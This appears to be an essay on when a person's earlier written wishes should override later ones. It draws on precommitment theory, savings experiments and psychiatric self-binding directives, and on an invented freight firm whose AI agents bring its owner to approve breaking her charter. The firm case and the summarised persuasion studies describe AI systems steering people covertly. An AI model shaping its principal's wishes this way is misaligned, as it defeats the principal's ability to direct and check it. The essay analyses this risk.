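# Earlier Stated Wishes as a Check on Later, Reshaped Wishes

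## A principal whose wishes change after handing over control

People who hand a task to someone else usually judge the result by whether it is what they want. Lawyers and economists use the term "principal" for anyone on whose behalf someone else acts, such as a shareholder, a patient, or a city that hires a contractor. The same test seems natural for an AI-run organization, meaning a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most of the daily decisions. By that test, the organization stays under human direction as long as it does what its principal wants.

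The principal's wishes can change after the handover, and the organization itself may contribute to the change. One possible remedy is to have the principal write down some wishes beforehand and to compare the organization's conduct with them. Similarly, patients leave instructions for a time when they can no longer decide about their care, and donors fix the purposes of charities that will outlive them. In each case, someone has to explain why a person's earlier wishes should count against later ones, and how much.

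### The freight firm

In an invented case, the owner of a freight firm turns its daily running over to a group of AI agents, which set prices, plan routes, deal with the bank and brief her every Monday. Before she steps back, she writes a charter, the instructions that a principal gives before handing over control. Its three clauses limit the firm's debt to twice its annual earnings, require her signature for any layoffs, and assign 30% of profit to a fund for the employees.

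Eighteen months later she rarely visits the depots, and most of what she knows about the firm comes from the Monday briefings. The agents propose borrowing up to four times annual earnings to buy a competitor's trucks, and ending the employee fund to put the money toward repayments. She gladly approves both.

How far has the firm drifted from human direction? That depends on the baseline, the standard from which one measures the departure.

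| Charter clause | Practice after 18 months | Departure from her present wishes | Departure from the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at most twice annual earnings | Four times annual earnings | None | Double the limit |
| No layoffs without her signature | No layoffs | None | None |
| 30% of profit to the employee fund | Fund ended | None | The full 30% |

The firm's drift from what she wants today is zero, and it would also be zero at six times earnings if she had approved that. But the firm has broken two of the charter's three clauses. An organization can have zero drift from its principal's current wishes either by doing what she wants or by bringing her to want what it does, and her signature would look the same in both cases.

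The firm has kept the layoff clause, but it protects the drivers only as long as the owner would refuse to sign. If the briefings can persuade her to approve the loan, they may well persuade her to approve layoffs too, and the firm could then dismiss half its drivers without breaking the charter. The limits on debt and the share for the fund are set as numbers, so they stay the same even if her views change.

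The philosopher Jon Elster raised the general problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983, online edition 2016). He asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the criterion of justice when the process being judged may have shaped those wants. His example is the fox in La Fontaine's fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are too green. The fox believes he loses nothing, but he thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he will not get them, so his opinion is a poor argument for keeping them from him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise a related question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asking which of a person's successive preferences should have authority when an AI assistant can change them.

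### Four explanations for one signature

The owner may still be right to depart from the charter, which she wrote eighteen months ago, before she had seen how the arrangement would work. Whether her new wish should prevail depends a good deal on where it came from, and there are at least four possible explanations for her approval.

She may have given in to temptation. Her settled view is still that a freight firm should borrow little and share its profits, but the trucks are for sale this month, and the money for them would come from the same account as this month's payment to the fund. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on this pattern, in which people plan to wait for a later reward while both options are distant, then reverse themselves as the choice approaches, although they have learned nothing new.

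Homer describes the best-known precaution against temptation in *The Odyssey*. Ulysses, warned that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, stopped his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast so that he could listen safely. When he heard the song and signaled for release, they bound him tighter, and they untied him only once the ship was out of earshot. If the owner is in Ulysses's position, the right response is to hold her to the charter until the temptation has passed.

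Or she may have lost the capacity to judge such matters. Illness or a slow decline that nobody has mentioned could cause this, so that she now signs loan agreements whose flaws she could once have found. Waiting won't help, because she will understand the next proposal no better than this one. Somebody has to find out whether she understands what a debt of four times earnings would do to the firm in a bad year. If she doesn't, somebody else has to decide for her, and the charter is good evidence of what she would have wanted.

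She may also have learned something new. Perhaps the firm has won a ten-year contract with a supermarket chain, and the steady income makes heavier borrowing reasonable. Perhaps the drivers have told her that they prefer higher wages to a fund. In that case the charter is out of date, and it makes sense to follow her new wish and rewrite the clauses, since holding her to the old figures would penalize her for learning more.

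The remaining possibility is that the organization influenced her. A reshaped wish is one that a principal holds because the organization serving them influenced them. The agents could produce one without saying anything false. They could mention the competitor's cheap trucks every Monday and interest rates once a quarter, and list the employee fund as a cost in every table. Framing alone can have a large effect. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical. The response is to change her sources and then ask her again. She could hire an outside accountant or spend a week talking to drivers. Until she has done something like this, her approval is weak evidence that the firm is following human direction.

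The line between learning and influence is the hardest to draw, since a briefing can both inform and influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that helps somewhat. It describes rational persuasion as influence that is open about its goals, supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to think them over. It describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. If the agents argued openly for the loan and gave the owner the figures on both sides, she has learned something, even though the information came from the firm.

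In practice the explanations overlap. The supermarket contract may be real, and the briefings may still have oversold it. Kanwal and Tran also report that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, so a small loan that she approved for good reasons could have made the large one easier to accept. Asking her probably won't settle the matter, because people can sincerely say they have thought it through whether they have learned something or been influenced. But misjudging the cause does harm either way, because treating learning as temptation leaves the firm with limits that no longer make sense, while treating influence as learning lets the agents, in effect, write their own instructions.

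### How easily AI systems change people's judgments

The fourth explanation would matter less if AI systems were bad at changing people's minds, or if people could tell when it was happening. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of either, though results vary with the subject.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, came closest to the owner's situation. In one part of a series with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, they asked people to divide a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a stable investment fund and a risky one. Some participants then read cards that favored one of the funds. Others chatted, for at least five exchanges, with an AI model that had a covert instruction to argue for one of them. The researchers looked at the people who had started out with most of their money in the other fund:

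| What participants saw | Switched their majority holding |
|---|---|
| One-sided cards, no AI | 153 of 435 (35%) |
| AI with a covert goal, under instructions not to deceive | 314 of 504 (62%) |
| AI with a covert goal, under instructions to use manipulative techniques | 327 of 502 (65%) |

The two AI groups did not differ significantly. Participants in both rated the chatbot about 3.8 out of 5 on whether its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves.

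The small gap between the AI groups may be the most worrying part for the freight firm. In the experiments on public policy, the researchers counted manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but it was about equally persuasive either way. An auditor who searched the Monday briefings for scare tactics and found none would therefore have established very little. However, when people chose between two nutritional supplements, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening a preference they already had.

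Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice being steered. They secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. Readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, about what chance would produce. The rate was 26.8% with a chatbot that merely showed the sponsored titles first, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22.3% of the readers in that last group reported noticing any steering. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, readers chose sponsored books less often (40.7%), but the share who noticed the steering also fell, to 14.6%.

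A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the rate only to 55.5%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. At the end, the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and repeated the offer. Among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so most of the people who had kept their book still wanted it. The owner of a firm has far better reasons to reconsider than someone choosing a book, but telling her that the briefings were slanted might still not be enough to bring back her earlier view.

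Both experiments were short, and in both the researchers gave the AI a side to argue. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, followed 981 people who talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned impersonal topics, the preference for AI hardly changed (20.2% to 19.0%). Participants only stated these preferences, and the researchers did not observe whom they turned to afterwards. The result is also ambiguous in the same way as the owner's signature. Perhaps the participants learned that the chatbot was a good listener, or perhaps a month of sympathetic replies changed their preferences in a way they would not have endorsed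 beforehand.

Much of what the owner reads is summary, and summaries can shift opinion without any conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock search pages on disputed health topics to 2,004 people. A short AI summary moved attitudes toward its slant by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect is modest, but it came from a single page.

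There is also evidence on the other side. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), most of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the rest served as advisors. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with a human advisor, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money. This may be because people already know how they feel about giving to charity, whereas few have firm views on two unfamiliar funds. If so, the owner's views on debt ratios are probably easier to change than her views on whether her drivers deserve a share of the profit.

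### Overriding, delaying and measuring

Even if everyone agrees that the charter should count for something, it could count with very different force. In the overriding use, an earlier wish takes precedence over a present order, so the agents refuse when the owner tells them to take the loan. In the delaying use, the agents hold off on the order until someone has completed set steps. They might wait ninety days while an outside accountant reports to her, and then borrow the money if she still wants it. In the measuring use, the agents carry out her order at once and use the charter only to record how far they have departed from it: debt at four times earnings against a limit of two, the fund ended, and the owner's approval based on the firm's own briefing.

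Overriding her current wishes needs the most justification, because it assumes that what she wrote eighteen months ago has more authority than what she says now. That is plausible if she is giving in to temptation, but hard to defend if she has learned something. It also requires someone fit to enforce her earlier wishes. Ulysses knew the danger would end when the ship had passed the Sirens, and the men who had to refuse him had wax in their ears and couldn't hear the song. The freight firm has no such end point, and the agents who would have to refuse the owner also write her briefings.

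A delay does less damage if the diagnosis is wrong, though she may lose the trucks to another buyer. It works well against temptation, which tends to fade. It works against influence only if she gets information from outside the firm while she waits, since ninety more days of the same briefings could make her more certain.

Measuring the change in the owner's wishes is the easiest use to defend because it doesn't require deciding whether her earlier or later wishes are right. If she has learned something, the entry in the record hardly burdens her, and she can explain it. But measuring does not stop the loan, and if the briefings did reshape her wish, the firm may owe the bank four years' earnings before anyone outside the firm reads the entry.

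## Why people bind their later selves

Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him up because he expected to want the wrong thing when he heard the Sirens. Economists call this precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalize a choice one expects to want later. It is the best-understood case of an earlier wish overriding a later one, and the theory is precise enough to show when the earlier wish should win and what the person gives up when it does.

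Jon Elster made the story the center of a theory of imperfect rationality in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A perfectly rational sailor would not need ropes, because he could listen to the song and sail on. Ulysses fell short of that, but he knew his weakness and found an indirect way to the same end. Elster also required that a person who binds himself set something going in the outside world, such as a rope, a contract or a crew with orders, so a private resolution does not count. (He later doubted that constitutions bind nations in this sense. Some psychiatric patients, on the other hand, sign agreements closely modeled on Ulysses's orders.)

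### A choice that reverses on day 10

People can often foresee a bad choice because they know they give extra weight to whatever is available immediately. This tendency is called present bias. In the simplest model of it, a person multiplies the value of every later reward by the same fraction, whether the reward is a day or a year away.

Suppose that the fraction is 0.5, and that a woman will have to choose between 60 on day 10 and 100 on day 11.

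| When she considers the choice | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 11 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 | 50 | Waiting for the 100 |
| Day 10 | 60 | 50 | Taking the 60 |

She learns nothing between day 0 and day 10, and the sums stay the same. She no longer halves the 60 because it is now available immediately.

Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. If she instead halved a reward's value for each day of delay, she would prefer the 60 on day 10, when it would be worth 60 to her and the other reward 50. She would also prefer it on day 0, because both values would be smaller by the same factor. She would be extremely impatient, but she would never change her mind, so she would have no reason to bind her later self.

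In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz considered a person who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed stock of money and can revise it later. He proved that if the weight the person gives a future date depends on how far away it is, the person is sure to keep to the plan only if that weight falls at a constant rate. Otherwise the person will generally abandon the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. Caring more about particular dates doesn't cause this problem. Someone may value champagne more on his birthday than on other days, but that preference doesn't grow as the birthday approaches.

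A person who does not foresee the reversal keeps making plans and breaking them, and Strotz calls him a spendthrift. A person who does foresee it can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Or he can accept that he will give in and choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

Suppose that on day 0 somebody offers the woman a fixed payment of 70 on day 12 instead of her choice between 60 and 100. The fixed payment is worth 35 to her. If she believes she will wait for the 100, she values the choice at 50, turns the offer down, and ends up taking the 60. If she foresees that she will take the 60, she values the choice at only 30 and accepts the 70. But if she can bind herself to wait for the 100, she should do that, since it is worth 50.

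Strotz found many everyday examples of precommitment. He took his university salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. He also argued that the woman's wishes on day 0 should take priority over her wishes on day 10 because both rewards are distant on day 0 and neither gets the extra weight, not because day 0 comes first. He was willing to trust people to divide their money between one distant year and another, and to let them bind themselves to that division, provided the binding period started a couple of years later. He was much more suspicious when someone gains something at once and leaves the burden to a later self.

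The freight firm's owner has a fairly good argument for her debt limit because she set it when no competitor's trucks were for sale. Her argument would be weaker if she had rushed the charter because she was eager to stop running the firm.

### Whose side a helper should take

People who bind their later selves need someone to help them, and that helper will eventually hear two contradictory instructions. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the helper's problem in a pair of lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), which begin with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith approaches with a hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs them not to do it, although he knows what will happen if the wound is left untreated. Until the iron touches him, he understands the stakes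 better than anyone. The sailors ignore his pleas, and when the story resumes he bears them no grudge.

Most changes of preference give people no reason to bind their later selves. People want different things at breakfast and at dinner, and when they plan ahead they normally want their later preferences to count. Schelling illustrates the difference with a hotel room. A guest who knows he will want to watch a film tonight usually makes sure the room has a television. Another guest who knows the same about himself asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra. Only the second guest is in conflict with his later self, because he wants to frustrate a preference he knows he will have.

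A principal's new wish is therefore no reason to hold her to an old instruction. Anyone who would hold her to it has to show that her earlier self would have objected to the new wish, and that the objection deserves respect.

Suppose a man asks his friends to keep him from driving home drunk, and later, drunk, releases them from the promise. Schelling thinks that in familiar cases like this one, people feel bound to the sober man who asked for help, because they will have to explain themselves to him tomorrow. But he doesn't think the earlier or more disciplined self always deserves support. A girl with anorexia may be determined not to eat, and few people would help her keep to that. Some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that it may be better to stop trying.

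Schelling also distrusts his own verdict on the easy cases. Nearly everyone sides with the person who set the alarm clock against the person who wants to stay in bed. But he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would prefer to sleep has no say. People who judge between someone's earlier and later selves usually resemble one of them, and they have their own interests in how others behave. In an AI-run organization, the obvious helpers are the agents themselves, who are far from neutral about the loan.

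### What binding costs

In the example so far, the woman loses nothing by binding herself, because the 100 is always the better choice. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that a real need, such as an urgent repair, arises by day 10 and makes the early money worth 150 to her. She would then be right to take it, and she would have agreed on day 0.

If she binds herself to wait, she gets 100 whatever happens. If she stays free, she takes the early money either way. It is worth 150 when she needs it and 60 when she does not, so on average she gets 150*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 + 90*p*. Binding is better only if 100 is more than 60 + 90*p*, which means that *p* must be below 4/9. (Seen from day 0, all these rewards lie in the future, so halving them would not change the comparison.)

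A third arrangement, better than both, is for her to bind herself but name a reliable outsider who can release the early money if the need is real. She then gets 150 when there is a need and 100 when there is none, an average of 100 + 50*p*.

| Chance of a real need | Bound | Free | Bound, with a reliable outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 69 | 105 |
| 30% | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 4/9 (about 44%) | 100 | 100 | 122 |
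| 60% | 100 | 114 | 130 |

How much an escape clause helps depends heavily on how reliable the outsider is. Suppose the chance of a real need is 10% and the outsider recognizes every real need but also approves some false claims. If he approves more than about 14% of the false claims, she would do better with no escape clause. If he approves all of them, she gets 69, the same as she would by staying free. An escape clause that let the freight firm's own agents certify the need for a loan could easily have this result, because those agents are the ones proposing the loan.

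Often no outsider can check how pressing a person's needs are. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) modelled such a person, who will have to divide a sum between spending and saving. Only she will see how pressing her needs are on the day, and she will be tempted to spend too much whatever they are. She can rule out any options beforehand. Amador and his colleagues proved that, as long as her possible needs have an upper limit, the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings.

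Temptation can look like need. Someone who gives the future a weight of 0.5 makes the same choices as an unbiased person whose needs are twice as pressing. If she wants to spend a moderately large amount, she may really need it, and a ban could do harm. But some amounts are so large that only temptation could lead her to ask for them, since even the greatest possible need would not justify them. Forbidding those amounts does her no harm. Amador and colleagues show that the best limit is slightly lower than the smallest of these amounts, because just below that point the benefit of protection outweighs the loss of freedom.

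In many cases she should set only the minimum and leave herself free to choose anything above it. This holds exactly when greater needs do not become rarer too quickly. If her weight on the future is 0.5, a need that is 1% greater may be at most about 3% less likely, over the range where the minimum leaves her free. Otherwise, the best rule is more complicated and might, for example, also forbid some middling amounts. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be, and strong temptation can even justify removing the choice altogether. For example, if her needs can take only two levels and her weight on the future is 0.5, she should leave herself a choice only if the greater need makes spending at least twice as valuable as the lesser one does.

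The paper also confirms the value of an outside judge. If someone else could verify the need, a contract could avoid the temptation entirely and give her the outcome she had wanted beforehand.

They apply the same reasoning to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, where the equivalent of a savings minimum is a cap on spending. The freight firm's debt clause is also a cap, since it lets the firm borrow as it likes up to twice its annual earnings. The theory supports that kind of limit better than it supports a detailed list of permitted loans.

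### Savings accounts in the Philippines

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested how people use such limits with their own money, working with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They first asked 1,777 current and former clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one, as present bias predicts. But 19.8% were more patient about the near choice, which the researchers attributed mostly to noise, so some of the first group's answers were probably noise too.

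The team then offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their money away until a date or an amount they chose. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the only financial difference. Of those clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to do so, while the effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. The account had escape clauses of the kind described above. A client could withdraw early with a hospital bill, a family member's death certificate, or official proof of a move out of the area. Nobody used these clauses in the first six months.

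After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to receive the offer than among those the bank had left alone. The difference was about 81% of what they had held before, but it was significant only at the 10% level. A third group received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of the special account. The average gain over this group was not statistically significant, though clients assigned to receive the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

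Half of the special accounts never received a deposit after the first. Still, 110 accounts reached their chosen date within the year, and in 109 cases the client rolled the savings over instead of withdrawing them. This is weak evidence that people still approved of the restriction after it expired, as Ahab seems to have approved of the sailors. Inertia could also explain the rollovers, especially in accounts that held only the minimum deposit of 100 pesos.

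A later experiment in the same part of the Philippines produced a more troubling result. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) recruited 913 people and helped them draw up savings plans for expenses such as school fees or house repairs. Everyone received an ordinary savings account containing 100 pesos. John also offered half of them an account that required regular deposits. Clients who missed deposits paid a penalty to charity, the size of which they had chosen themselves. She offered a quarter an account that restricted only withdrawals, much like the one in the earlier study.

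| | Regular deposits with a penalty | Restricted withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in bank savings from the offer, compared with people who received neither | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Adopters who did not follow through | 55% defaulted | 79% made no further deposit |

The deposit account clearly did more to raise average savings, but most people who opened one broke their commitment and paid 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after clients opened the account, so few of these clients had saved much. Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well, because illness and lost income would have interrupted people at various points, whereas most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan.

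John suggests that many clients knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so chose penalties that were too small. The woman choosing between 60 and 100 could make the same mistake. Suppose she believes that on day 10 she will give the future a weight of 0.55. She expects to value the 100 at 55, so she sets a penalty of 6 for taking the 60, which would leave it worth only 54. But on day 10 her weight is actually 0.5 and waiting is worth only 50, so she takes the 60 and pays the penalty. She would have been better off with a larger penalty or none.

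In another Philippine experiment that John reviews, smokers put money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the share who quit by three percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed the test. Penalties can work very well when the stakes are large and the targets modest. Data-entry workers who accepted a pay cut for low output, for example, met their targets 97.4% of the time. For the owner, a mild penalty for breaking the charter could be worse than none if she ends up paying it and taking the loan anyway.

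### Why few people ask for ropes

People rarely demand protection from present bias, which is surprising if the bias is common. David Laibson, an economist who did much to develop the theory of present bias, observes that markets have produced very few commitment products without help from behavioral economists or their students. Strotz guessed in the 1950s that people avoid commitment because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

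In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), Laibson considers whether a household should bind itself to complete an hour-long task, such as joining a pension plan, on the first day. The household loses $5 for every day it delays. The hour costs it $20 on average, but some days are much busier than others, so the cost on a given day is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $40. The household gives future costs 0.7 times the weight of immediate ones.

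The household should not bind itself, even if binding is free. In Laibson's model, it does the task on the first day when the hour costs it less than about $14.70. It delays for a little under two days on average, and its total cost in time and losses is about $16, compared with $20 if it binds itself. The household does procrastinate, but some of the waiting is useful because it does the task on a quiet day.

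Binding becomes worthwhile when delay costs more or when the household's busyness varies less from day to day. But even a $5 charge for setting up the contract removes most of the cases in which the household would want one. Overconfidence removes more, because a household that expects to give the future a weight of 0.85, when it will actually give it 0.7, underestimates how much it will procrastinate and sees less reason to bind itself. Laibson notes that other problems could give different answers, and that people may still want commitments that are free or nearly free.

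These results make it hard to interpret a missing charter. An owner who hands over her firm without written limits may have good reasons to keep her options open, or she may underestimate how easily her views will change. If she does write limits, she may make them too weak, as most of the savers who chose their own penalties appear to have done.

### When nobody foresees the later wish

The theory of precommitment covers only some of the ways wishes change. Strotz says explicitly that his planner abandons yesterday's plan "not because his tastes have changed in any unexpected way," nor because he has learned anything new about the future. The woman with the choice between 60 and 100 knows on day 0 what she will want, when she will want it, and that waiting would be better. Amador and colleagues allow for surprises in her needs, but she still knows in advance that temptation will push her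 toward spending.

A principal who hands over an organization may know none of this. The freight firm's owner could foresee that she would be tempted to borrow, so she limited debt. She had less reason to foresee that eighteen months of briefings might change her mind about selling the depots or dismissing the firm's outside accountant, and the charter covers neither. If the agents persuaded her to approve both, the firm's actions would match both her current wishes and the charter, so comparing them with either would show no departure. Broad limits, such as a ban on selling any major asset, could protect her against some surprises, but they would also block more of the decisions she would later have good reason to make.

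The owner's charter may also be wrong. On day 0 the woman has a clear advantage over her later self, because neither reward is close enough to distort her judgment. The owner had some advantage when she wrote the charter, because she was free of the agents' influence, but she also knew less about how the firm would run. She cannot use the theory of present bias to judge which difference matters more.

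Temptation also usually ends, as when the drunk man sobers up or Ahab's wound heals, and the person can then say whether the helper was right. But the influence of the Monday briefings may never end, and the book-catalog experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that telling the owner about it might not restore her earlier view. She may sincerely defend the loan for the rest of her life and never return to the view that would have led her to thank a helper for refusing it.

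## Ulysses contracts in psychiatric care

A person recovering from a manic episode can usually look back and judge whether the people who overruled them were right, which the freight firm's owner may never be able to do. Mania is a state of extreme energy or elation, often with reckless behavior and sometimes with delusions. In bipolar disorder, it alternates with depression and periods of good health. During the healthy periods, many patients can foresee that they will refuse treatment next time and regret it afterwards. Some sign a self-binding directive, in which they consent in advance to compulsory admission and treatment under stated conditions and ask clinicians to disregard a later refusal. This is the psychiatric form of a Ulysses contract, an agreement that others will enforce a person's present instruction even if that person later refuses.

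Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, retell the story of Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia, whom the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy first described. Medication keeps her well. After a long time without a relapse, she decides she no longer needs it and stops taking it. She grows distrustful, hears voices, disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to an emergency room. She recovers with treatment and goes back to work, but eventually stops the medication again. A directive would let her doctors step in when the distrust first appears.

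### From signature to treatment in Dutch law

The Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law explicitly provides for self-binding directives. It has done so since 2008, and the current rules come from a law on compulsory mental health care that took effect in January 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes the requirements. Patients must be at least 16 and have mental capacity, which roughly means being able to make a treatment decision in line with their own basic values. They write the directive with their clinician, and an independent physician checks their capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory care and specify the treatment, a maximum duration and when the treatment must stop. According to GGZ Oost Brabant's patient leaflet, *Zelfbindingsverklaring Wvggz*, a directive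 lets people choose the form of compulsory care they mind least.

The signature alone does not authorize anyone to treat the patient by force. Fivoor's *factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring*, a Dutch mental health provider's guide to the procedure, describes what happens when a patient deteriorates and refuses care. The treating clinician tells the medical director that compulsory care is necessary and prepares a request that draws on the directive. The medical director sends the directive to an independent psychiatrist, who writes a medical statement. When all the documents are ready, the public prosecutor submits the request to a court. If the court agrees, the clinicians may give the treatment the patient described, up to the time limit.

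Patients cannot revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it, so those who want to withdraw it have to do so when they are well. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, write that two features distinguish these directives from other psychiatric advance directives, this limit on revocation and the consent to compulsory care.

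Slow authorization can undermine the main attraction of a directive, which is speed. Ordinary compulsory care requires a risk of serious harm, and some patients do a great deal of damage to their finances, jobs and friendships before they meet that test. Scholten and colleagues report that authorization under a directive can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop within days. A nurse practitioner in one Dutch study recalled a case in which authorization should have taken three days but took longer, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that the patient needed care at once. After such a delay, clinicians may have to use an emergency measure that they could have used without a directive.

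*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) recommends a much faster procedure. The psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts would apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. A Dutch draft bill would also shorten the court procedure, and would let clinicians begin temporary compulsory care based on the directive before the authorization arrives, according to its explanatory memorandum (*Memorie van toelichting*, Internetconsultatie.nl).

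Elsewhere a directive has less force. German law makes advance directives binding, but doctors may treat a patient against their present wishes only if the patient meets the ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment, so patients cannot set their own. In England and Wales, patients can ask in advance for an assessment when certain symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker then decide whether to admit them, and may take the directive into account.

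Dutch law gives more force to an earlier request for treatment than to an earlier refusal. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) explains that Dutch patients have been able to refuse treatment in advance since 1995. But clinicians can override that refusal if a mental health condition makes the patient a danger to themselves or others and the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care. An earlier wish therefore has the most force when it agrees with what clinicians would want to do anyway.

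### Few directives, and trouble recognizing the trigger

Van Melle and colleagues report that very few Dutch patients have a directive and that compulsory care is rarely based on one. They interviewed thirteen professionals and a policy expert but, despite considerable effort, found only seven patients with a directive to interview. Lack of demand is part of the explanation, but many clinicians have also never heard of directives, and others think they take too much work or seldom succeed. One patient was shocked to learn how long the option had existed. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025) argues more generally that Dutch rules meant to increase patients' autonomy have also brought them more complexity and bureaucracy.

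People who have a directive may find it hard to say when it applies. One patient's directive allows for "a bit of excitement," but the patient admitted that it was hard to tell when normal excitement was turning into mild mania. In another case, a patient's sister, who had witnessed an earlier episode, warned the clinicians that things were going badly. They replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

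Communication can fail too. One patient had asked in her directive for medication immediately on admission, but the ward learned of the directive only a week later, when her outpatient team mentioned it.

Most of the people interviewed still thought directives were worthwhile. A psychologist said one patient's hospital stay could double if medication started late. The policy expert said having the document gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. The interviewees had chosen to write directives or help with them, so their views probably overstate the general enthusiasm.

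In Germany, Potthoff and colleagues spoke to 22 people, including patients, relatives, professionals and researchers, about self-binding directives. The discussion was hypothetical because German law has no provision for them. Participants worried about misuse. One professional described families in which ordinary quarrels get mixed up with the illness, so that a relative might bring out the directive during an argument and say it was time to use it. Participants wanted a second, independent psychiatrist to confirm that the patient had lost capacity. Patients tended to see early admission as help, even when it was involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication.

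### A survey of people with bipolar disorder

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of patients' views. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK invited the 20,134 people on its mailing list to complete an online survey. The study covers 932 respondents who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it.

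The survey also asked people to explain their answer, and 565 gave reasons that the researchers could use. In this smaller group, 463 (82%) were in favor, 37 (7%) were undecided and 65 (12%) were against. Respondents could give more than one reason:

| Reason or concern | In favor (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
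| Directives are hard to write or apply properly | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Overruling me would violate my rights or dignity | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Directives bring practical benefits, such as quicker treatment or lower risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |

Supporters mostly described a clear break between their thinking when well and when ill. One said that being depressed was like being a different person, who wants to die although the healthy person does not. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, even though lawyers and ethicists usually defend directives as a way to reduce risk.

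The opponents had different reasons. Some denied that illness invalidates a decision, and one wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected psychiatrists to press for a directive covering mania as well as depression. A few had nearly the opposite worry, that an old document might prevent doctors from giving the right treatment.

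The results need caution, partly because only 5.6% of those invited, including carers, completed the survey, and people who care about advance planning were presumably more likely to respond. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women, and many had a university education. The main question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it didn't mention force or hospital. The 82% figure also slightly overstates support, because only 31% of undecided respondents gave usable reasons, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents.

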